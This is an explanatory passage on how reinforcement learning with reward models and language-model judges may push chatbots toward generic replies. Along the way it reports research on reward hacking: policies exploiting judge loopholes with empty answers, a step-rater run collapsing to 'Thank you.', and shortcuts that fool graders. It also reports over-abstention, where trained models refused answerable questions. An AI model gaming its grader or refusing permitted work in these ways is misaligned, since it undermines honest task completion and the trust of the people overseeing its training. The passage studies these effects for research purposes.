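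### Reward models

The reward models that developers use to train chatbots mostly learn from preferences, meaning people's choices between two replies to the same context. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of choosing reply A over reply B is

σ(R(c, A) − R(c, B)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts R until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

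The formula uses only differences between scores, so it has no threshold at which a reply becomes acceptable. An acknowledgement such as "okay" will score low if people usually saw it beside a useful answer and chose the answer, and higher if they often saw it beside something false or offensive. A preference-based reward model is therefore a plausibility-based rater only if the people who made the choices cared only about plausibility.

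There seem to be few direct tests of how reward models score empty replies, but indirect evidence suggests that they favor longer text. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length. All else being equal, a reward model with that bias would score a two-word reply lower than a longer one.

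Xu and colleagues studied whether reward models for mathematics use the context at all. Their models take a problem and a worked solution and estimate the probability that the solution is correct. The models are trained on solutions marked right or wrong, not on preferences. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem, scored them, altered the input, and measured how much the scores changed.

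Deleting the problem changed the scores least. It also barely reduced accuracy when the reward model had to choose the best of 16 candidate solutions. Averaged over four sets of problems, the chosen solution was correct 66.5 per cent of the time with the problem and 66.1 per cent without it. The scores changed more when the problem contradicted the solution, either because it was a different problem or because its numbers had been replaced. Replacing the numbers had an especially large effect on the simpler word problems.

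A rater might judge a mathematical solution on its own because the working tends to restate the numbers and reveal what the problem was. An acknowledgement carries no such information. The difference between missing and conflicting context may still carry over to conversation, since a rater that mostly checks for conflict will find none in "that makes sense". However, cutting a solution down to its final answer changed the scores more than any other cut, so these models clearly respond to how much of the working is there. The experiments cover only mathematics, so they are weak evidence about how a reward model for conversation would treat "okay".

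### Language models as judges

Developers can also have a language model rate a reply by giving it the conversation, the reply and a set of criteria. Vasselli and colleagues had several language models rate replies from 1 to 5 on content, relevance, grammar or naturalness, and overall quality. They then replaced the human reply with one of seven stock replies, including "Hello", "I don't know" and the "fantastic! how are you?" that ADEM had rated so highly.

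GPT-4o scored the stock reply at least as high as the human one in only about 2 per cent of cases on DailyDialog and 1 per cent on Topical-Chat. For Llama 2, an older and weaker model, the figures were 10 and 14 per cent. The wording of the stock reply also mattered. An earlier version of GPT-4 failed to prefer the human reply to "I don't know, what do you think?" in 30 per cent of cases on DailyDialog, but rarely made this mistake with a plain "I don't know". For GPT-4o, the 30 per cent figure fell to 4 per cent.

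GPT-4o penalised generic replies in this test, but it was instructed to. The lowest content score was reserved for replies that were "generic or boring", and the description of the lowest overall score also mentioned generic replies. Without those words, stock replies might have been rated higher, since Vasselli and colleagues found that the grammatical ones still scored high on naturalness. The same model can therefore be a plausibility-based rater or a stricter one, depending on a line or two in its instructions.

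The choice of stock replies also limits what the test can show. Most are odd things to say mid-conversation, and none is a plain acknowledgement like "okay" or "that makes sense". A judge could reject "Hello" for being out of place without noticing that it was empty. The test also compared the stock replies with replies written by people, while training compares a policy's attempts with each other, and some of those will be wrong or confused. A judge that ranks "I don't know" below a good human reply might still rank it above a bad specific one.

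More recent judges have a different bias. *Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan et al., 2026) compares human and machine judgements of casual conversations among three simulated people. Six language models wrote the conversations, on topics such as recipes and planning an imaginary heist. Eight graduate students and three language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged which conversation in each pair was more natural, more engaging and better overall.

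The language-model judges agreed with people only slightly more often than chance would predict, scoring between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was also low among people, at 0.29, but much higher among the judges, at 0.68. The judges seem to have favoured the same style. Conversations written by GPT-5.1 won 44 per cent of their comparisons when people decided and between 86 and 100 per cent when the judges did. The judges also tended to prefer models that wrote longer turns, even though they were instructed not to let length influence them. This pattern comes from only six models, so it could reflect something else about their style.

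Samanta and colleagues then put the turns of the GPT-5.1 conversations in random order, so that replies no longer followed from the turns before them, and compared the results with intact conversations by a smaller model, Qwen 3 30B. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each preferred the scrambled conversation on all ten topics. But the conversations differed in model as well as order, and people had ranked Qwen last of the six. The judges may have noticed the disorder and still preferred GPT-5.1's sentences. Comparing the scrambled conversations with the same conversations in their original order would have isolated the effect of order.

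If the judges really do overlook order, they are poor raters of coherence and instead reward fluent, full, assistant-style sentences. That bias would work against a bare "okay", but the study rated whole conversations, so it has no scores for single replies. In *Style over Substance*, another version of the study, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues add that the judges could detect extreme changes of topic. An acknowledgement never changes the topic, so it would pass that check in any conversation, but a judge that favours longer turns would probably still mark it down.

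## When the safe reply is the better choice

Raters might accept "okay" in most contexts and still accept a good specific reply more often. The third premise, that the acknowledgement is the better choice, therefore depends on how often the system's specific replies fit and how much a reply can gain or lose.

### The threshold

In a given context, let g be the average score of the generic reply. A specific reply scores h if it fits, which happens with probability p, and l if it doesn't, with g somewhere between l and h. The specific reply then averages ph + (1 − p)l, so it beats the generic reply if

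ph + (1 − p)l > g.

Subtracting l from both sides gives p(h − l) > g − l, and so

p > (g − l) / (h − l).

With yes-or-no labels, h is 1 and l is 0, so the threshold is g. For GenericBot's stock replies, g was 0.70, so DialoGPT, which scored 62 per cent, would have done better by copying them. People scored 97 per cent in free conversation and would almost certainly have done worse by copying them.

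In the test by Adiwardana and colleagues, 62 per cent of DialoGPT's replies made sense, made up of 39 per cent that were specific and 23 per cent that were vague. If all of the 38 per cent that failed were attempts at something specific, then 39 of every 77 specific attempts succeeded, or about half. Some of the failures were presumably vague replies in the wrong place, so the true rate is higher, but it could still be well below 70 per cent.

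These are averages over all contexts, and a policy can choose differently in each one. Suppose a system's specific replies fit 90 per cent of the time in half of its conversations and 34 per cent of the time in the other half. Specific replies everywhere would score 0.62 and stock replies everywhere 0.70, but specific replies in the easy half and stock replies in the hard half would score 0.80. So the threshold favours "okay" only in the contexts where the policy's specific replies are likely to go wrong.

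### The same threshold in question answering

Researchers who want language models to admit ignorance instead of guessing already use this formula. Their generic reply is "I don't know", which usually scores 0, while a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses λ points. The confidence threshold for answering is then λ/(1 + λ). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this threshold to a 1970 result by Chow. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, sets the penalty at 4, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80 per cent sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that ordinary right-or-wrong grading has a threshold of zero, because a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know".

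| How the rater scores | h | g | l | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense or not, with stock replies passing 70 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Makes sense or not, with stock replies passing 90 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Right or wrong, no credit for "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers lose 1 point | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answers lose 4 points | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0.80 |

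A quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a blank would have to deduct 9 points for a wrong answer to produce a threshold of 0.90. A rater that judges only whether replies make sense, and accepts "okay" nine times out of ten, discourages specific replies just as strongly without deducting points.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tested the formula by training two language models to answer factual questions from NaturalQuestions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure. *TIAR* (2026), another paper on teaching models to abstain, derives the same threshold. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 41 per cent of the questions it attempted and Qwen 2.5 7B on 34 per cent. Both were below the threshold, so the formula predicts that training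 should make them say "I don't know" more often. The share of questions to which Llama replied "I don't know" rose from 6 to 54 per cent, and Qwen's rose from 33 to 83 per cent. When Gao and colleagues used right-or-wrong scoring instead, which puts the threshold at zero, both models stopped saying "I don't know".

Llama had learned, at least roughly, which questions to answer, since 75 per cent of the answers it still gave were correct. But both models also stopped answering questions they could have answered. Qwen's correct answers fell from 23 to 12 per cent of all questions. Gao and colleagues report that models trained this way often refuse everything. Che and colleagues prove that a policy that can treat each question separately ends up close to the threshold, while one that handles all questions with the same few parameters can move towards refusing every question. The generic reply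 can therefore spread to contexts where it isn't the better choice.

### Why the cap on the score matters

A plausibility-based rater gives every fully acceptable reply the same top score. If "okay" already averages 0.70 out of 1, a specific reply can gain at most 0.30 and can lose 0.70. A remark that changes the speaker's plans earns no more than a dull one that happens to fit. The closer the generic reply's acceptance rate is to one, the closer the threshold is to one, and if the rate were exactly one, a specific reply could tie but never win. (A rater that paid extra for specificity would raise h and so lower the threshold.)

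The cap on the rater's score makes a policy act as if it were risk-averse, even though training only maximises the average score. Suppose a generic reply is worth 0.9 to the listener, while a specific reply is worth 2 half the time and 0 the other half. The specific reply is better, because it is worth 1 on average. But if the score is capped at 1, the specific reply averages only 0.5 and the generic reply still scores 0.9, so training would steer the policy towards the generic reply.

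In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise news articles using a rater that checked only whether the summary was consistent with the article. Including a casualty figure or a date earned nothing from this rater, and getting it wrong lowered the score. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. In another experiment, which used a rater trained on people's preferences between summaries, the summaries roughly doubled in length. This difference suggests that the news summaries became less specific because of the choice of rater, not because of reinforcement learning in general. The news summaries were still about their articles, so the model drifted towards vagueness but did not collapse into giving one reply.

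### Average and worst case

People often describe the safe reply in terms of its worst outcome rather than its average one. Suppose the chatbot from the first section has lost the latest message and knows only that one of its three users sent it. It can say "That makes sense" or make the remark about evening calls. The rater now gives graded scores between 0 and 1.

| Who sent the message | "That makes sense." | "She'll be on the same clock as you, so evening calls will still work." |
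|---|---|---|
| The woman whose sister is moving to Lisbon | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The woman who wants cars off the bridge | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The man who is switching pharmacies | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lowest score | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average if all three are equally likely | 0.53 | 0.40 |

"That makes sense" has the higher minimum and the higher average. But the average depends on how likely each sender is. Let w be the probability that the message came from the first woman, and split the rest equally between the other two. The generic reply then averages 0.7w + 0.45(1 − w), and the specific one averages w + 0.1(1 − w). The specific reply gains 0.3 if the guess is right and loses 0.35 on average if it is wrong, so it comes out ahead when

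0.3w > 0.35(1 − w),

which means when w is above about 0.54.

Choosing the reply with the highest minimum is called maximin, and it ignores w. If the chatbot were 99 per cent sure who had written, the specific reply would average 0.99 against 0.70 for the generic one, but under maximin it would still choose "That makes sense". Standard training maximises average reward, so it gives no reason to expect such extreme caution.

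Few chatbots are as poor at identifying the context as this one. A current language model can read the whole message, so the 0.1 that the remark would have scored with the man at the pharmacy is irrelevant.

The rater may still reject the remark in the context where the policy uses it. The first woman might be upset that her sister is leaving and find the cheerful tone grating, or the rater might be unusually strict. If the policy reads the context well, the worst case across contexts no longer matters, and the choice again depends on p and the threshold.

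### The trouble with "worst-case penalty"

With yes-or-no labels, saying that an acknowledgement minimises the worst-case penalty is an uninformative way to state the third premise. Any reply that one rater rejects in one context gets the worst possible score, which is 0. The remark about evening calls would fail in many more contexts than GenericBot's replies did, but the worst score is 0 for both.

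The claim holds only under an additional condition. Graded scores are enough, as in the table, where a minimum score of 0.3 beats one of 0.1. Limiting the contexts can also be enough. If the policy's input shows that the other person is telling a light-hearted story, raters may accept "I see" at any point in the story but could still reject a specific guess about what happens next.

Another repair is to ignore the very worst outcomes and look at a low quantile. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value at risk at level α as the lowest score z for which at least a share α of outcomes score z or less. The paper applies it to the responses a model might give to one prompt, but it can also describe scores across contexts. GenericBot failed 30 per cent of the time and DialoGPT 38 per cent. At any level up to 30 per cent, both have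 a value at risk of 0, and at any level above 38 per cent, both have a value of 1. GenericBot has the higher value only in the narrow range between.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes, is smoother. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train models to avoid their worst outputs. Over the worst half of outcomes, GenericBot averages 0.40 and DialoGPT 0.24. GenericBot's lead is 0.16, compared with 0.08 on the ordinary average, but the ranking is the same.

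When raters label each reply yes or no, a reply's acceptance rate determines its whole distribution of scores. Any criterion that always ranks a higher acceptance rate above a lower one must therefore order replies the same way as the average score, apart from ties. Considering worst cases then adds nothing to the simpler claim that the generic reply has the higher acceptance rate.

### Risk-averse objectives

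With graded scores, a dislike of risk can reverse the choice. Suppose the confused chatbot is 70 per cent sure that the message came from the first woman. On average, the specific reply scores 0.73 and the generic one 0.63, but the specific reply is also the bigger gamble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula that covers the whole range from the average to the minimum:

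−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain score and E is the average over its possible values. When β is very large, the result is the ordinary average. As β shrinks, low scores count for more, until only the minimum matters. Hahami and colleagues derived it for uncertainty about the reward model, but the arithmetic is the same for uncertainty about the context.

In the example, the specific reply still scores higher at β = 1, by 0.64 to 0.61, but the generic reply scores higher at β = 0.5, by 0.60 to 0.54. A policy can therefore weigh how likely each sender is and still choose "That makes sense" because it is safer. This is a more reasonable version of the worst-case claim than maximin.

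A common shortcut is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Here the generic reply scores higher if the multiple is above about 0.7. A large multiple can rank replies wrongly. With yes-or-no labels and a multiple of 2, a reply that passes 10 per cent of the time gets −0.08, below the 0 for a reply that never passes. Hahami and colleagues similarly warn that a heavy variance penalty can push the result below the lowest score from any reward model.

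Risk-averse training doesn't automatically favour empty replies. CVaR training, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is based on the spread of a model's responses to a single prompt. If the model has learned which response scores highest, it can give that one every time, which maximises both the average and the worst outcomes. The training therefore favours consistency, but this leads to a generic reply only if the model can't reliably produce a good specific one. A penalty for drifting from the original model can also stop the model from settling on a single response. Liu and colleagues regard casual conversation and creative writing as low-risk uses, in which too much caution can needlessly make responses less helpful or less varied.

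A learning algorithm can also become risk-averse without being designed to. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy, a simple method that usually picks the option with the best average payoff so far and occasionally picks at random. When it repeatedly chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the probability that it picks the certain payoff approaches one over time, even though the two options are equally good on average. After some bad luck with the gamble, the algorithm seldom tries it again, so it rarely gets the data that would correct its low estimate. The bias can persist for a while even if the gamble is better on average.

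A similar bias could favour an acknowledgement that consistently gets a middling score over a specific reply that sometimes does very well and sometimes fails. The comparison is loose, because reinforcement learning for language models adjusts the probabilities of replies directly and doesn't keep a table of average scores. The bias also requires a difference in variance, so it wouldn't favour either of two replies with the same acceptance rate under yes-or-no labels, because their variance is the same.

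### Pessimism about the reward model

Some developers do build a worst case into the reward, but it is a worst case over raters, not contexts. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and one response is to train several reward models and use the lowest score any of them gives. For a context c and a reply y, the pessimistic reward is

min over i of Rᵢ(c, y),

where Rᵢ is the score from reward model i. The worst-case score of a fixed reply is instead the minimum of R(c, y) over the contexts c that the policy can't tell apart. A reply has a good pessimistic reward if every reward model likes it in this context, even if it would be absurd in all others.

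This pessimism could still favor an acknowledgement. Suppose five reward models all give "okay" 0.5, and give a specific reply 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The specific reply has the higher average, 0.72, but its minimum is 0.4, so "okay" wins. This requires the models' scores to be close together for "okay" and spread out for the specific reply, which is plausible because acknowledgements are familiar. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions that pessimistic methods may penalize policies too heavily when they stray far from the data, which might discourage unusual remarks more than stock ones.

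The experiments don't show this happening. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to follow instructions, using five reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. They compared three ways of combining the five scores, which were the minimum, the average, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. To check whether the language model was improving, they scored its answers with a much larger reward model. Using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced the tendency for the training reward to rise while the larger model's score fell, and also adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model prevented it.

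The sample answers that Coste and colleagues printed are not generic. Asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained on the minimum named Seattle-Tacoma and gave its distance, the travel time and the cost of getting there. It also listed the Aquarium of the Pacific, which is in California, as a nearby attraction, so pessimistic training evidently hadn't stopped it from including details it might get wrong. The policy trained on a single reward model did worse because it repeated itself at length, not because it was vague. However, the samples cover only two prompts, and both asked for content, so a bare "okay" would have been a poor response to either. They are therefore weak evidence about casual conversation.

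Eisenstein and colleagues compared several ways of combining five reward models and found that taking the minimum score worked less well overall than the others. The drift towards vaguer news summaries also appeared when they trained on any single reward model or on the average of all five, so taking the minimum was not the cause. They also found that combining reward models gives no protection from errors that all of them share, so if all five overrate "okay", their minimum will too.

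Pessimism comes closest to producing an empty reply with a third kind of minimum, taken over the steps of a single response. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematical problems using a rater that scored each step, and let the worst step determine the reward. An extra step can lower a minimum but never raise it, so a response with very few steps has fewer chances to lower its reward. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a one-step response passes 95 per cent of the time, while all the steps of a ten-step response pass only about 60 per cent of the time.

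When Cheng and colleagues trained models with the step rater alone, the models improved at first but eventually learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. They attribute this to the rater's design, not to taking the minimum of its step scores. The rater scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave "Thank you." a high score even though no solution followed. Summing the step scores instead made training fail much sooner, after about 25 updates rather than 270 in the run they describe, but those models wrote preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Taking the minimum may have favored short replies, but the models settled on "Thank you." because the rater scored it highly for any problem.

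## How training reaches the reply

A high score affects training only when the policy produces the reply that earns it. Acknowledgements have an advantage because many models already produce them. Rewarding an acknowledgement in one context also strengthens the policy's tendency to produce it in others. But this tendency grows only while the acknowledgement scores higher than the average of the policy's other replies.

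### What the model already says

Wu and colleagues explained the habit in older chatbots by splitting the prediction of a reply into choosing its words and putting them in order. If S is the set of words in reply y, then

log p(y | c) = log p(S | c) + log p(y | S, c).

When a remark has K equally good answers, the probability the network can give to the words of any one answer falls roughly as 1/K, so open-ended remarks are the hardest to learn from. The argument for the second term is that the network mostly learns which word orders are common in general. Context therefore has little influence on which words the network chooses or how it orders them. The derivation depends on rough assumptions, such as treating the words as independent, so it explains a tendency toward bland replies but doesn't prove that every such network will produce them.

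They tested a remedy on about six million pairs of messages from the Chinese social network Douban. During training, they penalised the network whenever it failed to rate the true reply above a randomly drawn one by a set margin. Common replies are drawn often, so the penalty falls on them most. Annotators judged 27 per cent of the original network's replies informative and another 21 per cent merely usable, a category that included "Yes, I see". With the penalty, the shares were 36 and 15 per cent.

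In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, Khayrallah and Sedoc measured how often chatbots trained on everyday conversations scored "I don't know" above the true reply, after adjusting for length. They tested the chatbots on their training conversations, which should have favoured the true reply. The baseline chatbot still scored "I don't know" higher 71.5 per cent of the time. Filtering generic replies out of the training data only reduced this to 62.1 per cent, while better training settings on the unfiltered data reduced it to 4.7 per cent. Yet people rated the improved chatbot's replies hardly more interesting, at 2.7 out of 5 instead of 2.6.

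A reply can rank first and still be fairly rare. The network described in the first section, which was trained on film subtitles, gave "I don't know" an average log-likelihood of −0.91. If that is an average over three words, the whole reply had a probability of about 6.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning usually works with sampled replies, so the relevant quantity is propensity, meaning how often the policy produces the reply before training on the rater begins. A propensity of 6.5 per cent is easily high enough for training to reinforce the reply.

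Recent assistants have different habits. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less likely than people to acknowledge what the other person had said. In the sample dialogues in *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 used words like "uh huh" only after further training on conversations. Assistants more often say too much. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) classified 45 per cent of their turns as giving more than the user had asked for. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that models preferred specific descriptions even when they didn't know much about something and a vaguer description would have been safer.

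Models also repeat longer patterns. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that a single pattern of paraphrasing what the person said and validating their feelings matched 88 to 92 per cent of supportive replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The pattern made up at least half of the text in the replies it matched. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) found that three older models repeated the same kinds of move from turn to turn about twice as often as human supporters did. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), some conversations between copies of the same model drifted into mutual appreciation with less and less new content.

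The validating half of these replies is often context-independent, but the paraphrase depends on the context. "You've raised an important point" works much like "okay", and a modern assistant is probably far more likely to say it. The models named in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones may differ.

### How every context adds to the same tendency

A language model gives each possible reply a number, its logit, and the reply's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Suppose the logit of reply y in context c has two parts:

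logit(c, y) = u(y) + v(c, y).

The first part, u(y), is the same in every context, and the second is specific to one context. Real networks have no separate parameter for u(y), but they use the same weights in every context, so training on one conversation affects replies in others.

Let p(c) be how often context c comes up, and let V(c) be the policy's average reward there, which is the sum of π(y | c)R(c, y) over all replies. Raising the logit of one reply takes probability from the others in proportion to what they have. If the logit rises by a small amount ε, the reply gains επ(y | c) before this adjustment, and the policy gives up the same amount of its average mixture of replies. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

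p(c) × π(y | c) × (R(c, y) − V(c)).

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives this result in a more general form, for sequences of decisions. The shared part u(y) enters the logit in every context, so its gradient is the sum over all of them:

Σ p(c) × π(y | c) × (R(c, y) − V(c)).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common contexts, and the rater accepts half the policy's replies in each. The policy says "okay" 3 per cent of the time in every context, and the rater accepts it 70 per cent of the time. The gradient on the shared part of "okay" is 0.03 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.006. The policy also makes the remark about evening calls 3 per cent of the time in the one context where it fits, and almost never elsewhere. The rater always accepts it there, so its gradient is 0.03 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 1,000, or 0.000015. The gradient for "okay" is 400 times as large, although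 the remark is the better reply in its context.

This calculation understates what specific replies have in common. Reading the last message carefully improves replies in every context, so training in every context reinforces that skill, even though it isn't tied to any particular wording. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore a similar competition between a general habit, reasoning about how one will be graded, and skills particular to each task. If the general habit scores better at the outset and carries over between tasks at least as well, more varied training lets it become dominant from a lower starting probability. An acknowledgement carries over almost perfectly but can't improve with practice, whereas careful reading can, so more varied training could help either of them. The post warns against taking its model's details seriously.

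Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model on one prompt changes its behaviour on others. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with a loophole in the grading and recorded when the models began to use it. They then built a simulator in which rewarding the loophole on one problem could make its use more likely on the rest. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a small model, they predicted when the loophole would take over in a larger one, with a typical error of 11 per cent.

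The same reasoning applies to kinds of reply as well as to exact wordings. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that training changes the average level of a trait according to an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a fixed yes-or-no trait, such as being an acknowledgement, the change in its share after one update is

m × (ω − 1),

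where m is the current share and ω is the average factor by which the update multiplied the probability of replies with the trait. If m is zero, the trait can't grow, however much the rater would have liked it.

Their experiment used multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user about the answer. They rewarded a model with half a billion parameters only for correct answers, whether or not those matched the hint. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every hint, including the wrong ones in the test. Following a hint takes no arithmetic, and the habit presumably spread because even hints that were right half the time were more accurate than the small model's own calculations.

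### Why a competent policy says it less

The bracket R(c, y) − V(c) can be negative. If the policy says "okay" equally often in every context, the shared push is positive only when the acceptance rate of "okay" is above the policy's average score. If "okay" were accepted as often as GenericBot's replies, training would make it more common in a policy as weak as DialoGPT and less common in one that talked as well as people do.

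Training compares each reply's score with the average for everything the policy currently says, including muddled replies. An acknowledgement can therefore grow faster than a better reply for a while. Suppose that in some context the policy gives an acknowledgement 30 per cent of the time (average score 0.7), a good specific reply 5 per cent of the time (average score 1) and a muddled reply the rest of the time (average score 0.3). The overall average is 0.455. The push on each reply is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and that average, which is 0.3 × 0.245, or about 0.074, for the acknowledgement and 0.05 × 0.545, or about 0.027, for the good reply. The acknowledgement grows faster because the policy gives it more often. As the muddled replies disappear, the overall average rises, and once it passes 0.7 the acknowledgement starts to shrink.

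Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from an AI alignment group, simulates a similar competition between an honest way of doing a task, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a shortcut that fools the grader every time. If both start out equally common, the policy learns the shortcut. If the shortcut starts out rare, the policy learns the honest method first and switches to the shortcut only after much more training. In conversation the order is reversed, and the policy learns the acknowledgement first and eventually replaces it with the good specific reply.

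Training is certain to reach the good reply only in theory. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that a policy with a separate logit for every option in every situation reaches the best policy if it follows the exact gradient for long enough. Real training estimates the gradient from samples. If a good reply's probability has fallen to one in a million and training draws 256 samples a step, the reply will turn up about once in 3,900 steps. A run could easily end before then, with the policy still producing "okay". Chance also matters early in training. In Geodesic's simulations with sampled updates, runs from the same starting point ended in different places.

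The context part of the logit, v(c, y), lets the policy drop "okay" after questions and keep it after statements, so if the network distinguishes contexts well, "okay" may remain in only a small share of conversations.

### What a penalty for drifting does

When developers penalise drift from the starting model with weight β, the best policy has a simple form, which Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, use as their point of comparison for another training method:

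π(y | c) ∝ π₀(y | c) × exp(R(c, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model. Two replies with the same reward keep the ratio they started with. Without a penalty they don't. Geodesic proves that if two replies tie for the highest reward and something else scores lower, the one that starts out more common keeps pulling further ahead. The penalty therefore removes one route by which "okay" could crowd out replies that are just as acceptable.

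However, it also preserves any head start a reply had before training. Suppose "okay" starts with a probability of 3 per cent and the remark about evening calls with 0.01 per cent, a ratio of 300 to 1. The rater always accepts the remark and accepts "okay" 70 per cent of the time. At the optimum, this difference in score multiplies the remark's odds relative to "okay" by exp(0.3/β). With β at 0.1, this is about 20, so "okay" is still about 15 times as likely. The remark becomes the more likely reply only if β is below about 0.053.

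However, no single remark has to become more likely than "okay". If good specific replies together start with 40 per cent of the probability, they already outweigh "okay" by 13 to 1, and a penalty makes it hard for training to undo that. With a strong penalty, a varied starting model is therefore fairly likely to stay varied, while a bland one will stay rather bland. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers must tune it carefully.

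### Exposure

The most direct test of how a policy finds an empty answer comes from mathematics. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language models that judge whether an answer matches a reference answer. These judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a stray symbol or a bare assurance that the solution is right. A judge may have many such flaws, and the researchers asked which one a policy would exploit first.

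A reply's exposure is its propensity (how often the policy gives it) multiplied by its acceptance rate (how often the judge accepts it). Exposure is zero if the policy never gives the reply or the judge always rejects it. Multiplying exposure by the number of samples per training step gives the expected number of rewards for that reply per step. For example, an acknowledgement with a propensity of 3 per cent and an acceptance rate of 70 per cent has an exposure of 2.1 per cent. With 256 samples per step, the policy would receive about 5.4 rewards for it each step.

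Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems to measure how often each judge accepted a typical example of each of 14 kinds of empty answer. The policy, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave such answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. So before the reinforcement learning, they briefly fine-tuned it on data that included them. They made three starting policies, and each kind of empty answer replaced 0.3 per cent of the fine-tuning examples for one policy, 1.2 per cent for another and 4 per cent for the third. This let them vary the policy's propensity to give each kind of answer while keeping the judge the same.

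The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four of them combined four judges with all three starting policies and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Another nine used the other three judges on the hard problems, and the last three were controls with nothing planted. The judge's verdict was the only reward, with no penalty for drifting. Lyu and colleagues counted a kind of answer as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

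The policy exploited an empty answer in 12 runs. In all 12, the first kind it exploited had the highest exposure. That kind had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it led on neither measure, only on their product. In the main runs, no kind of answer that began with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step became established.

Exposure also predicted how soon a kind of answer took hold. The number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to the answer's exposure, as if the policy needed a certain number of rewards to learn the habit. By the fitted formula, the acknowledgement with 5.4 rewards a step would take hold after about 50 steps, if everything else were the same as in the runs used to fit it.

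Because the 14 kinds had together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two kinds planted, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one kind and either propensity or acceptance rate alone predicted the other. They recorded their predictions beforehand, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six tests.

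They also repeated four earlier runs with one kind of answer blocked by rule. In the two runs where they blocked the earlier winner, another kind took its place, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Similarly, if a developer banned "okay", the policy might soon produce "That makes sense" instead.

In four of the runs with two kinds of answer, the kind that won at first had the lower acceptance rate. In three of those four, the other kind later took over. Once the first winner made up most of the samples, the average score approached its acceptance rate, so only an answer the judge accepted more often could still gain. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the better-accepted answer by then, so that answer could not take over. A good specific reply could displace an acknowledgement in the same way, but only if the policy still produces such replies.

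### Hard prompts and competent policies

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Exploitation never developed on easy problems, which the model had solved five to seven times, even when empty answers were expected to earn as many as 9.4 rewards per step at the start. The judges were no stricter on easy problems, accepting 14.7 per cent of the empty answers on both sets.

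The difference came from the competition. Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO, a method whose baseline is the average score of the answers sampled for the same problem, and which then divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

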